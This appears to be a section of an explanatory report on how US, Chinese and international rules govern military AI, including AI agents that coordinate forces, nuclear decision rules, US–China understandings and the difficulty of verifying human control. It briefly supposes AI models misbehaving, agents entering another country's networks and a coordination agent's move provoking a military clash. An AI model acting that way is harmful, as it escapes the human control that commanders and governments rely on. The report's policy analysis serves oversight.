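The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It binds the Pentagon's organisations, including the military services and the combatant commands. Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

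The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Nevertheless, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the latest revision added a working group and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

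An agent that schedules tankers or moves patrol boats falls outside the directive unless officials treat it as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the military should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That might bring some of Maven's targeting functions under the directive, but probably not tanker scheduling. A bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4697, would define an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", the definition could cover software that only selects targets, if officials accept that such software is a weapon system.

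The June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appeared to be in force on 4 December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

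NSPM-11 covers more than weapons, so it is more relevant to coordination. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable" and requires contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval. The contract requirement protects commanders from losing their software during an operation, but a supplier that noticed its model misbehaving might also need permission to shut it down.

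Congress has some means of checking compliance. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes an enacted provision on notification of waivers under the directive. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing AI models among the same defence act's notable provisions. Because the framework deals with models and not only with weapons, it could in principle cover coordination software.

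### Rules on nuclear weapons

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. AI also should not compromise the checks on whether an order is genuine.

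AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. A conventional coordination system could therefore introduce a mistake into a president's briefing without anyone violating Section 1638.

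Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Their agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it doesn't mention conventional operations that could bring such a decision closer.

### Agreements with China

In the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military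 Situations* (2026).

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers conventional operations and therefore some coordination. But neither account defines "major action". In the blockade scenario, the movement of a tanker aircraft at 15:00 helped to provoke a major military action, though nobody would have called the movement itself major.

The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's one-page statement as light on details. A channel could be useful if one country's AI agents entered the other's networks, because the first government would need to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor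 Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

Past hotlines haven't always stayed open under strategic pressure. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. Their militaries held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication group on 2 and 3 November 2026. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The earlier hotline's history supports them, since a government that rarely uses a line in quiet times may think it loses little by going silent to show anger.

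### The UN and the REAIM summits

International bodies have produced broader texts with less force. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain. The resolution covers coordination software but doesn't bind states. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and said that states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a report from Russian state media. He can't impose a ban, and states haven't agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A ban on weapons also might not affect AI agents that only move forces.

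Governments also hold summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China didn't. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. These texts cover decision support as well as weapons, but the countries with the most advanced military AI are less obliged than others to follow them.

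| Rule | Whom it binds | Whether it covers coordination software | Who can verify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Mostly not, unless officials treat it as part of a weapon | Pentagon reviewers and, in part, Congress |
| Section 1638 | The US government, as a statement of policy | Only where it affects nuclear decisions | Congress, in part |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nobody legally | No | Nobody from outside |
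| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Nobody legally | Perhaps, for "major" actions | Nobody from outside |
| US–China AI channel | Nobody legally; both governments agreed to set it up | Yes, if its failures count as "incidents" | Each side, by seeing whether the other answers |
| REAIM texts | Nobody legally | Yes | Nobody from outside |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Nobody by itself, though the law it refers to is binding | Yes | Nobody from outside |

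### Why governments can't check each other's software

Nuclear arms control depended on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a headquarters requires human approval. Even if an inspector watched an officer give approval, the headquarters could remove the requirement later that day.

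The same difficulty arises in the two-player game, where informal promises fail unless each state can detect and punish the other's delegation. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures as an alternative for now. These aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what a state may own. For example, two navies could tell each other which movements their software may order without a person's approval. Neither could verify what the other said, but an officer who saw an odd movement could at least compare it with what the other navy had disclosed.

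Governments could also make rules about what software-directed forces do. If two navies agreed to keep their uncrewed boats five miles apart, neither would need to inspect the other's code, because both could check the distance by radar.
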